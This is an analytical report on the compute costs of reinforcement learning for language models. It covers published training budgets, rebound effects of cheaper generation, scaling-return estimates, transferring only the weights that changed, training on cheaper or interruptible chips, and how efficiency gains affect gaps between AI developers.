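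Some combinations of methods will probably give a smaller speed-up than their separate results suggest. Speculative decoding helps most with the few rollouts that run much longer than the rest, so stopping unpromising rollouts early leaves it less to speed up. Drafts copied from earlier rollouts work best when the same problems recur, which happens less often if a filter keeps changing the selection. Asynchronous training makes old rollouts staler, which limits how many a developer can safely reuse. The survey's proposed test is to run the baseline, each method alone and both together, then compare the combined speed-up with the product of the separate ones. For methods that change what the policy learns, all four runs would have to be compared at the same accuracy.

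## Do savings lower training budgets or pay for more training?

So far the savings seem to have paid for more training. DeepSeek, OpenAI, xAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, all increased the compute they put into reinforcement learning between 2024 and 2026, while generation was getting cheaper. None has published figures showing how much of the increase was due to cheaper generation. Some of it would surely have happened anyway, because the first runs were so small.

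### Guessing R1's bill

DeepSeek-R1 has the best-documented training cost, and an early estimate of it shows how hard such costs are to guess. Before DeepSeek published its costs, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated that the reinforcement learning cost about $1 million. The estimate assumed 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 problems and 64 answers per problem, at an average of 4,000 tokens per answer, for a total of about 2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. Epoch AI named the batch size as its biggest uncertainty.

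DeepSeek later published its own figure, $294,000, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper. The R1-Zero run, which the $1 million estimate mainly describes, accounts for $202,000 of that. The $294,000 doesn't include about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The estimate was about five times too high in dollars but roughly a hundred times too high in tokens. It was based on batches of 65,536 rollouts, but R1-Zero's batches held 512. If its answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the run generated about 21 billion tokens, and the chips would have achieved only about 2% of their 16-bit peak. Epoch AI had assumed that reinforcement learning would run about as efficiently as pre-training and had dismissed even 5% as unrealistically low. Overestimating the efficiency partly offset overestimating the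 tokens, so the dollar error was smaller. By this reckoning, R1-Zero's run took about 0.2% as many FLOPs as pre-training the base model but almost 4% as many GPU-hours.

### Other reported costs

Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours, or $280,000 at $2 per hour. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this was less than 1% of the FLOPs used to train the original base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed far less reinforcement learning, about 46,000 rollouts in 90 steps, which took under 0.01% of its pre-training compute. But Nvidia first fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft did the same with reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. These figures exclude the cost of training DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

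Small developers also report using a small share of their compute for reinforcement learning. *EngGPT2* reports about 4,000 GPU-hours for all post-training, out of 250,000 for the whole project. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 H200-hours for the released reinforcement learning run, compared with about 35,000 for continued pre-training and 17,000 for fine-tuning. That run lasted only 40 steps, and the figures exclude discarded runs and experiments.

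*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost but doesn't give an amount. If the pre-training cost is the 2.66 million GPU-hours that Epoch AI calculates for DeepSeek-V3, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, 1.8 times R1's total. Post-training included using reinforcement learning to train specialist models for six domains, which produced data for the final model.

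### How fast the share has grown

OpenAI said that it trained o3, announced in December 2024, with ten times as much compute as o1. The figure comes from a chart in the launch video, but the presenters didn't explain the chart's horizontal axis. Epoch AI interprets the axis as reinforcement learning compute, because the earliest version of o1 is plotted at a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on a hard mathematics exam. A model trained with so little total compute, including pre-training, would be very unlikely to score that high.

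Reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing that fast for long. Epoch AI estimated that total training compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the reinforcement learning portion had grown tenfold in a few months. If that portion starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold every four months, it would reach the total in about ten months, and after that it could grow only as fast as the total.

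By mid-2025, developers differed widely in how far they had scaled up reinforcement learning. In June, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) described labs' spending on it as generally small, especially next to pre-training. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) called the labs "laser focused on scaling compute for RL".

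The clearest figures from 2026 come from Cursor, which is not one of the largest labs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that it scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training had. For a later model, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that additional training and reinforcement learning made up 85% of total compute. That includes continued pre-training on code, so the share of reinforcement learning alone is unknown. Cursor built this model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so it didn't have to pay for the other 15%.

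| Model | Reported amount | What it covers | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 H800-hours | Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1, fine-tuning data | 5.5% of GPU-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | under 1% of FLOPs |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not given | All post-training | over 10% of cost |
| EngGPT2 | 4,000 GPU-hours | All post-training | 1.7% of GPU-hours |
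| Indic-first model | 763 H200-hours | One reinforcement learning run | 2% of GPU-hours for continued pre-training |
| Composer 1.5 | not given | All post-training | over 100% of compute |
| Composer 2.5 | not given | Additional training and reinforcement learning | over 500% of compute |

The last column mixes units. To convert FLOPs into dollars, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs twice as much as a FLOP of pre-training. If xAI's chart is in FLOPs, reinforcement learning would have made up about two thirds of Grok 4's GPU bill, rather than half.

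### When a lower price raises the bill

Economists call it a rebound effect when people respond to a more efficient technology by using more of it. Cheaper tokens make longer answers, more attempts at each problem, and training on harder tasks worth paying for. If the policy solves a task once in 100 attempts and each attempt costs 4 cents, a single success costs $4. Halving the cost of an attempt would lower that to $2, which a developer who won't pay $4 might be willing to pay.

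Whether total spending rises depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price changes by a factor p, spending changes by a factor of

p^(1 − e)

A lower price reduces spending when the price elasticity of demand is below 1 and increases it when the elasticity is above 1. If tokens cost half as much and their use triples, spending on tokens rises by half, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.6.

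In reinforcement learning the total can rise by more than that, because the extra tokens also have to be scored and used in weight updates. Suppose generation makes up 70% of the cost of a $100,000 run. Halving the price of generation and tripling the number of rollouts raises its cost from $70,000 to $105,000. Scoring and weight updates haven't become cheaper, so their cost triples from $30,000 to $90,000, and the total almost doubles, to $195,000.

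The learning curve gives some idea of what the elasticity should be. Suppose that every extra point on a test is worth the same amount V to the developer, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds b points, as in the straight-line law. The developer should keep buying compute until the next unit costs more than the points it adds are worth, which happens when

spending = V × b / ln(10)

The price of compute doesn't appear in this formula. If a point is worth $100,000 and a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the best budget is about $434,000 whatever compute costs. If the price halves, the developer spends the same amount, trains with twice as much compute and gains 3 points.

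Near the ceiling of an S-shaped curve, extra compute improves performance less, so only part of the saving goes to more training. On the standard ScaleRL curve, the gap to the ceiling there is roughly proportional to compute to the power −1.92, which gives a price elasticity of demand for compute of 1 / 2.92, or 0.34, in magnitude.

| What the developer faces | Compute used after its price halves | Spending |
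|---|---|---|
| A fixed target score | unchanged | 50% |
| The ScaleRL curve, close to its ceiling | 1.27 times | 63% |
| The straight-line law | 2 times | 100% |
| Use triples | 3 times | 150% |

On these curves, a developer who values every point equally reaches the last row only at the very start of an S-curve, where returns are still accelerating. Otherwise, spending rises only if something else makes extra training more valuable, such as longer answers that raise the ceiling, new kinds of tasks, or a competitor's better model.

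Some of the saving may also lower the training budget without lowering the company's total spending, because the company can use chips freed from training to serve customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

### Four cases that look like rebound

Developers lengthen rollouts because accuracy improves, and they have done so with both linear and full attention. MiniMax raised the maximum length in training from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens for MiniMax-M1, which uses linear attention. DeepSeek also doubled the limit for R1-Zero, which uses full attention, and MiniMax trained M2 on very long agent tasks after going back to full attention. Linear attention probably lowered the cost of M1's extension, but there is no sign that MiniMax made the extension because of it.

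DeepSeek-V3.2 is better evidence because DeepSeek explains its decisions in the paper. It identifies slow attention on long texts as an obstacle to effective post-training, and too little post-training compute as a separate weakness of open models. DeepSeek addressed both in the same model by making long rollouts cheaper and raising the post-training budget from about 5% of the pre-training cost to more than 10%. It also trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty on long answers.

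With Composer 1.5, Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold within months. None of the savings described so far cuts the cost of a whole run by close to a factor of 20, so Cursor must have spent more unless it had found a much larger saving. The company attributes the model's improvement to the larger scale and doesn't mention cheaper generation.

Outside estimates suggest that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 cost less than that of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with rough numbers. GPT-4.5 might have taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance, making the final run cost about a ninth as much.

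OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, nevertheless rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected the fall in compute for the final training run to be temporary. It argued that OpenAI had lacked the time, training tasks and experience to scale post-training on a larger model, and forecast that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5. This saving came from a better training method, though, so cheaper tokens might have a different effect.

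### Ord's ten-thousandfold estimate

If extra reinforcement learning brings poor returns, developers have less reason to spend their savings on it. Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that the returns are poor. By his estimate, a developer needs about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to get the improvement a user gets by using 100 times more inference to let the finished model think longer.

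Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam against compute, on a logarithmic scale that covers a factor of 100. With more inference compute, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. With more reinforcement learning compute, it rises from about 33% to 66%, which Ord treats as half the slope, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, compared with two in inference compute.

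Ord checked this against the chart from the o3 launch, in which accuracy climbs from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grows 10,000-fold. He also compared models at different answer lengths. o3, trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. On two other tests, GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens. That would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but Ord infers that increase from the pattern, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the pattern.

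The figure of 10,000 is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. It assumes a gain of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, but a rise from 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase is 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that slope, gaining 60 points takes 4,300 times more compute. The o3 chart gives about 7,400 times.

Ord doesn't claim that reinforcement learning was a bad investment. If o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of its base model and o3's added 10%, the tenfold increase raised the total cost of training by only 9%. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies that total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by almost 10. Ord therefore expected perhaps one or two more cheap jumps beyond GPT-5.

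Longer training is a one-time expense, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. If a reinforcement learning run costs $1 million, a run ten times as large costs $9 million more and, by Ord's rule, lets users get the same results with a third of the tokens. The larger run pays for itself if serving the original model would have cost more than $13.5 million. Cheaper generation lowers both training and serving costs, so it doesn't clearly favour longer training or longer reasoning.

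### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees with much of this, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, and that using more inference is often the more efficient option for tasks a model can already solve. It mainly disputes the size of the gap and how long high costs last.

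The data are thin. Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts whose absolute amounts OpenAI removed, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. (Ord did find a version of the o1 charts with relative numbers on the axis, so the factor of 100 itself is fairly secure.)

Algorithms have probably improved as well. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's accuracy rises more than twice as steeply with compute as plain GRPO's on comparable tests, though those tests used far less compute than o1 or o3 did. If accuracy rose 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, rather than the 15 in Ord's estimate, reinforcement learning would need 100 times more compute to gain 60 points, the same as inference, instead of 10,000 times more. OpenAI also had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs.

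Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models that learned by imitating larger ones.

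This last argument addresses Ord's worry about users' bills better than his point about training. Frontier developers want abilities that no model has yet, and falling prices for last year's abilities don't show what the next ones will cost. But the reply does make the 10,000-fold figure look more like a description of OpenAI's early method than a law. Cursor's results also show that at least one developer still found reinforcement learning worthwhile after spending more on post-training than on pre-training.

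### Dividing a budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning

A developer could also spend the saving on pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* is the most direct study of this choice. Shen, Li and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to play chess, because testing many combinations of pre-training and post-training on large language models would have been too expensive. The models learned first from human games, then from synthetic reasoning, and finally by GRPO on puzzles with a single best move at each turn.

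For each total compute budget, the researchers looked for the best point to switch from pre-training to reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, using nearly all of it for pre-training worked best, because a weak model gains little from reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

They then extended the straight-line law to include pre-training:

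R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

Here R is the fraction of puzzles solved on the first attempt, L is the loss (prediction error) after pre-training, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pre-training tokens, C_RL is the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref is again the reference amount. A lower loss raises the score at a given C_RL, and more pre-training tokens make the line steeper. They extrapolated from this law and found that the best share rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

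These are shares of FLOPs. At Epoch AI's midpoint utilisations, 28% of the FLOPs would be about 44% of the GPU-hours. The best split would also change if the developer paid by the GPU-hour, because reinforcement learning would then cost more than the study assumes.

If returns to pre-training and reinforcement learning were both exactly logarithmic, the best split of the budget between them wouldn't depend on prices. If reinforcement learning halved in price, a lab would spend the same share of its budget on it and get twice as much. In the fitted law, however, more of either stage raises the return on the other. Cheaper reinforcement learning therefore also makes extra pre-training more valuable, and some of the saving could reasonably go there.

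The answer also depends on what the developer wants. When the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models, and more pre-training was often a better use of the budget. Reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at puzzles they could already sometimes solve, although it also led them to some new moves on hard ones.

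Results from chess models this small can't determine the budget for a large language model, but some evidence from language models supports them. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that learned mathematics, where longer pre-training led to higher scores and faster improvement. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Sasha Rush also reports that lower pre-training loss led to better results after reinforcement learning in a much larger coding model.

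### Smaller models and longer pre-training

A larger model uses more compute for every token it generates. The Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss from a given amount of pre-training compute. The rule doesn't account for the compute used to generate tokens after training. A developer who expects to generate many tokens may do better to train a smaller model on far more data, which is called over-training.

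In his lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Reiner Pope estimated how to divide compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving users. He used a rule of thumb that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest where the two are equal, so he gave each stage a third of the compute. Model size then cancels out of the calculation, and the three stages should handle roughly similar numbers of tokens.

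Pope guessed that a leading model serves 50 million tokens per second for two months, or about 200 trillion tokens, so pre-training should use a similar number. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters would be trained on only 2 trillion, so this model would be over-trained by a factor of about 100. Pope presented all this as guesswork and said that splitting the budget equally between training and serving would be just as defensible as splitting it in three.

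The hundredfold figure comes from the volume of serving, although the lecture's published heading attributes it to reinforcement learning. Pope sets pre-training equal to serving, and leaving reinforcement learning out of that calculation wouldn't change the result. Shen and colleagues, who counted pre-training and reinforcement learning but not serving, found no systematic departure from the Chinchilla rule. The two results don't conflict, because only Pope includes serving, which favours small models more than pre-training or reinforcement learning does.

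When generation gets cheaper, there is less reason to train a small model on more tokens instead of a larger model on fewer. Suppose that a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens performs as well as a model with 200 billion trained on 38 trillion. At 40% utilisation on H100s, pre-training takes about 42 million GPU-hours for the small model and 32 million for the large one. At 5% utilisation in decode, the small model then saves about 1.1 million GPU-hours for every trillion tokens it generates, in training or for users, so it makes up for its extra 10 million GPU-hours of pre-training after 9 trillion tokens. If generation becomes twice as efficient, the small model has to generate 18 trillion tokens to make up for them.

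At Pope's 200 trillion tokens, the small model would still be much cheaper. For a model with few users, halving the cost of generation could make the larger model cheaper, and each of its rollouts would need twice as much arithmetic outside attention as the small model's.

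## Can rollouts be generated on cheaper or scattered chips?

Some developers already generate rollouts on cheaper or scattered chips. In two well-documented tests, moving rollouts to cheaper chips cut training costs by between a fifth and a little over a third. Nearly all of that saving came from lower rental prices, so it depends on what a developer already pays for chips.

### Why rollouts move more easily than training

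A machine that holds a copy of the policy can generate a rollout without exchanging anything with the other generators. If it fails, the run loses at most the rollouts that machine had in progress. The trainer's chips, however, have to combine their gradients before they can update the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the gradients of a 32-billion-parameter model at 128 GB. Four trainers in different places would have to exchange hundreds of gigabytes each time they combined their gradients.

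If the generator is far from the trainer, it has to send finished rollouts to the trainer, and the trainer has to send back new weights. The rollouts are small. At 8 bytes per token, enough for the token and its probability, 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens come to 131 MB. The weights are thousands of times larger. A one-terabyte checkpoint (a saved copy of all the weights) is 8 trillion bits, so sending it over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Real transfers can be slower. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.5 minutes for a trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions. In synchronous training, the generator would sit idle during the whole transfer after every update.

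### Sending only the weights that changed

Most of that transfer is unnecessary, because an update leaves about 99% of the weights in the generator's copy unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky trace this to rounding. The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, while the generator uses a BF16 copy, which changes only if the weight w moves by more than about |w|/256. For a typical weight of 0.019, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁵, but one update at a usual learning rate moves the weight by only about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The 32-bit copy accumulates these small movements, and after about 25 updates in the same direction the BF16 copy moves to the next available value.

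In five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the share of weights left unchanged averaged about 99% and never fell below 98%. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *SparseRL-Sync* that at least 98% of weights stayed the same in four models with up to 671 billion parameters. In their 30-billion-parameter model, an update changed over 99% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6% of the BF16 weights and 0.07% of the FP8 weights. A higher learning rate would change more weights, but rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests.

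For each changed BF16 weight, the trainer sends the new value (2 bytes) and its position (4 bytes). If a fraction ρ of the weights changes, the message is 3ρ times the size of the full checkpoint. Hu and colleagues' compression can reduce this to about 1.6ρ. The table assumes a one-terabyte checkpoint and ρ = 1%.

| What the trainer sends | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
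|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Changed weights | 30 GB | 24 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Changed weights, compressed | 16 GB | 13 seconds | 2 minutes |

The generator ends up with exactly the weights it would have received in a full transfer, so this method adds no rollout-training mismatch. Transfer time shrinks somewhat less than transfer size, because the software also has to find, pack and apply the changes. In tests with NeMo-DCR, Jiang and colleagues found that updates arrived 12 to 40 times as fast as full checkpoints. They assumed that 3–5% of the weights change, which is more than they saw in practice.

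Sending only the changed weights saves little time within one cluster, since weight transfer took only about 1% of each step in the runs by Iso and colleagues. It mainly lets a developer use chips in other places. Cursor did this for Composer 2, a trillion-parameter model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts, and each downloaded "a handful of gigabytes" of changes per step from shared cloud storage. Fireworks AI, which hosted the rollouts, describes a sample run in *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*. The changes averaged 20.3 GiB, compared with 1,024 GiB for a full checkpoint. The trainer also sent a full copy occasionally, so total traffic fell by 94% rather than 98%.

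### Interruptible chips

Cloud companies rent out spare chips at a discount in exchange for the right to take them back at any moment. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these "spot" machines for rollouts and keeps training on reserved ones. The reserved chips generate rollouts at the start of each step and then switch to training, while spot machines with two H100s each finish the rest. Training stays synchronous, so the rollouts don't become stale.

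A manager program records every token as the spot machines generate it. When the cloud company reclaims a machine, another one processes the unfinished text in a single prefill pass and continues from there. In one test, three of six machines became unavailable 200 seconds into a step. Continuing the interrupted rollouts added 76% less delay than restarting them.

Wu and colleagues compared RLBoost with the verl framework running on the reserved chips alone.

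| Model | Throughput | Tokens trained per dollar | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.66 times | +34% | −25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.97 times | +49% | −33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.51 times | +28% | −22% |

These figures are averages over three two-hour records of real spot availability, which the researchers replayed on ordinary machines. In the record with the fewest machines, the gain in tokens per dollar for the 14-billion-parameter model fell to 37%.

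The saving depends on spot chips being much cheaper than reserved ones. Wu and colleagues assume $10.47 per hour for a reserved H100 and $2.66 for a spot one. With six spot machines available throughout, the eight reserved chips and 12 spot chips together did about 2.25 times as much work as the reserved chips alone. At those prices, the cost per token fell by 39%, but it would have risen by 11% if all the chips had cost the same. A developer who already rents chips for $2 per hour, the price DeepSeek assumes, would finish sooner with these spot machines but wouldn't save money.

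DeepSeek uses interruptible chips within its own cluster, where the scheduler can stop any job to make room for a more urgent one. Its rollout service for V4 logs each token immediately and saves the KV cache when the scheduler stops a job. If a hardware fault destroys the cache, the service rebuilds it from the log.

Restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch would waste work, and DeepSeek points out that it would also bias training towards short answers. Suppose the policy is equally likely to generate a rollout that takes 10 minutes or one that takes 60, and interruptions come at random, once an hour on average. The short rollout finishes without interruption 85% of the time and the long one 37%. If the generator sampled a new rollout after every interruption, about 70% of the finished rollouts would be short.

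### Gaming cards over the internet

In *ECHO-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the trainer on four A100s and generated rollouts on rented RTX 5090 gaming cards connected over slow internet links. They used hourly prices of $3.06 for an A100 on Google Cloud and $0.35 for an RTX 5090 on vast.ai, a rental marketplace. Training Qwen3-8B to a given accuracy on the 2024 AIME cost 33–36% less than with eight A100s.

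Their figures imply that about eight gaming cards, at a total of $2.80 per hour, did the work of four A100s that together cost $12.24 per hour. Even free gaming cards would have cut the total cost by only 46%, because training still required another four A100s and each step took 8% longer. The A100 price also comes from a large cloud company, while the gaming card price comes from a marketplace. If each A100 cost $1.50 per hour and the gaming cards' price stayed the same, the saving would be about 21%.

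Slow links also mean that the developer has to rent more cards. Song and colleagues calculate how fast the generators must be to keep the trainer busy:

rollouts per second ≥ κR / (κT − B)

where R is the number of rollouts per training step, T is the time per step, B is the time to deliver new weights, and κ is the number of steps between deliveries. In their tests, a step took about 1,631 seconds, and one delivery took 1,437 seconds even though the cards passed the weights along to one another. With a delivery every two steps, the generators would have to be 1.8 times as fast as with instant delivery. ECHO-2 sends all the weights each time, so sending only the changes would remove most of this extra requirement. Fewer deliveries would help too, but they make rollouts staler, and training became unstable when Song and colleagues allowed rollouts to be 11 steps old.

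For a 32-billion-parameter model, the saving was only 4.6%. The baseline was stronger, because Prime Intellect's PRIME-RL already generated rollouts on separate chips and had an ideal network. The gaming cards were also less suitable for a model this large. Its weights take up 64 GB at 16 bits, so each copy needs at least three 32 GB cards. ECHO-2 used 76 cards for rollouts, while PRIME-RL used ten H100s.

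Prime Intellect had earlier used PRIME-RL to train *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with rollouts from volunteers' chips around the world. Each new set of weights took an average of 14 minutes to reach the volunteers, according to Miahi and Belilovsky. The system generated rollouts and trained at the same time, so this delay didn't hold up training. Because a volunteer could tamper with the model or run it at lower precision to save money, separate validators checked the rollouts with a method called TOPLOC before the trainer used them, an expense that a developer with trusted chips avoids.

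### Which chips suit decode

Decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth and capacity, so it leaves much of a chip's arithmetic speed unused. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US export controls, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory (96 GB) and bandwidth (4 TB per second). It could decode slightly faster than an H100 but take nearly seven times as long to compute gradients.

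The next table divides each chip's bandwidth and memory by the hourly prices in the two studies.

| Chip | Price per hour | Memory | Bandwidth | Bandwidth per dollar | Memory per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $0.35 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 5.1 TB/s | 91 GB |
| H100, spot | $2.66 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s | 30 GB |
| A100 | $3.06 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 0.7 TB/s | 26 GB |
| H100, reserved | $10.47 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s | 8 GB |

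The gaming card looks far better on both measures, but many small memories can't always replace one large one. Each copy of the model needs its own set of weights, and if a copy spans several cards, they have to exchange data for every token. Gaming cards lack the fast links that data-centre chips use for this. Long rollouts also need a lot of memory. The cache for one 100,000-token rollout of MiniMax-M2 takes up 25 GB, most of an RTX 5090's memory, before counting any weights.

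Spreading a fixed number of rollouts over more chips also makes each batch smaller, which raises the cost per token unless the extra chips are cheaper.

### The idle hours of a serving fleet

A company that serves a model to users needs enough chips for the busiest hours, so some are idle at other times. Rollouts can fill those hours because no user is waiting for them, and the generator can pause them when traffic returns. A fleet of 1,000 chips that is busy 60% of the time on average has 9,600 spare GPU-hours a day. Over 11 days, that equals the GPU-hours used in DeepSeek's whole R1-Zero run, although the trainer would still need its own chips.

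Fireworks AI states that Composer 2's rollouts shared a pool of chips with production traffic, but it sells this service and gives no figure for the saving. A chip has to load the policy before it can switch from serving users to generating rollouts, so very short gaps in traffic are of little use. The spare hours are also free only if the company has no other use for them. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens was growing faster than supply, which suggests that some companies could sell those hours instead.

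### Training on a single card

If the model is small enough, one graphics card can both generate the rollouts and train the model. *Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a gaming card with 16 GB of memory.

*EpiLoRA* (2026) describes training on one card in more detail. It reports 7.2 GPU-hours for a 200-step run with a 9-billion-parameter model on an L40S, a data-centre card with 48 GB of memory. The generator and trainer take turns and share one copy of the model's weights. The trainer stores those weights in FP8, which saves 6.5 GiB. The software also frees the KV cache's memory between rollouts, so the cache can use 21 GiB during rollouts instead of 10.

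These savings rely on LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser, or 144 GB for a 9-billion-parameter model and 16 TB for a trillion-parameter model. Just generating rollouts with the larger model would take at least 32 RTX 5090s at one byte per parameter, with no room for a cache. The links between cards then become the problem, which doesn't arise when the model fits on one card.

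The workloads also differ. R1-Zero's run took about 14,000 times as many GPU-hours as the one on the L40S. An agent's rollout can last for hours and need its own sandbox, and a cheaper graphics card doesn't speed that up. However cheap its rollouts are, a small model's performance may also level off before it reaches the target, as the ScaleRL curves showed.

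## Who gains from cheaper reinforcement learning?

If every developer gets the same saving, a leader with ten times as much compute as a follower will still have ten times as much. Both can train models they couldn't train before. Whether the gap between their models narrows depends largely on how close both are to the best score their training can reach. A follower narrows the gap more reliably with methods that help the leader less, such as training on the answers of the leader's model.

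### Two developers and one saving

Suppose a leading developer has 10 units of compute and a follower has 1. A new method that makes both four times more efficient gives them the equivalent of 40 and 4 units. On an S-shaped learning curve like ScaleRL's, with steepness and midpoint both set to 1, a developer with compute C achieves a fraction C / (1 + C) of the possible gain.

| Curve | Compute at the start | Gap before | Gap after |
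|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | 10 and 1 | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 |
| S-shaped | 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08 | 0.29 − 0.04 = 0.25 |
| Straight line, b points per tenfold increase | any tenfold ratio | b | b |

With a tenfold ratio, the gap on this S-curve is widest, at 0.52, when the leader has about 3.2 units and the follower 0.32. Shared savings widen the gap until they reach that point and narrow it afterwards. Those who say efficiency closes the lead and those who say it widens the lead may therefore both be right, about different tasks. The gap should shrink on mathematics problems that the best models nearly always solve, and grow on long agent tasks that even the leader's model rarely completes.

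A leader near a ceiling can also move to a higher one. On the standard ScaleRL curve, for a model that starts at 30%, a leader with 25,420 GPU-hours scores 60.6% and a follower with a tenth of that scores 45.5%. Making both four times more efficient brings them to 61.0% and 59.0%, two points apart. But with that much compute, the leader could instead reach 64.0% by switching to answers of up to 32,000 tokens. The follower wouldn't have enough compute to benefit from longer answers, so it would be five points behind.

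### Wider access and better models at the top

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of the same saving. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the leader. Both terms come from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to savings in training data.

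Suppose a model is good enough for some job once it has made half of the possible gain on the S-curve above. The leader starts with 0.5 units of compute and the follower with 0.05. One fourfold saving gives the leader the equivalent of 2 units, which is enough for the job. The follower needs three such savings, which give it the equivalent of 3.2 units. By then the leader has the equivalent of 32 units and has made 97% of the possible gain, compared with the follower's 76%.

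How long the follower waits depends on how fast efficiency improves. With fixed budgets and a fourfold improvement every year, making up a tenfold shortfall takes log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years. With a tenfold improvement every year, it takes one year. Pilz and colleagues are mainly concerned with dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws to attack. They see the delay as time for governments and large developers to prepare defences, so faster efficiency gains leave less time to prepare.

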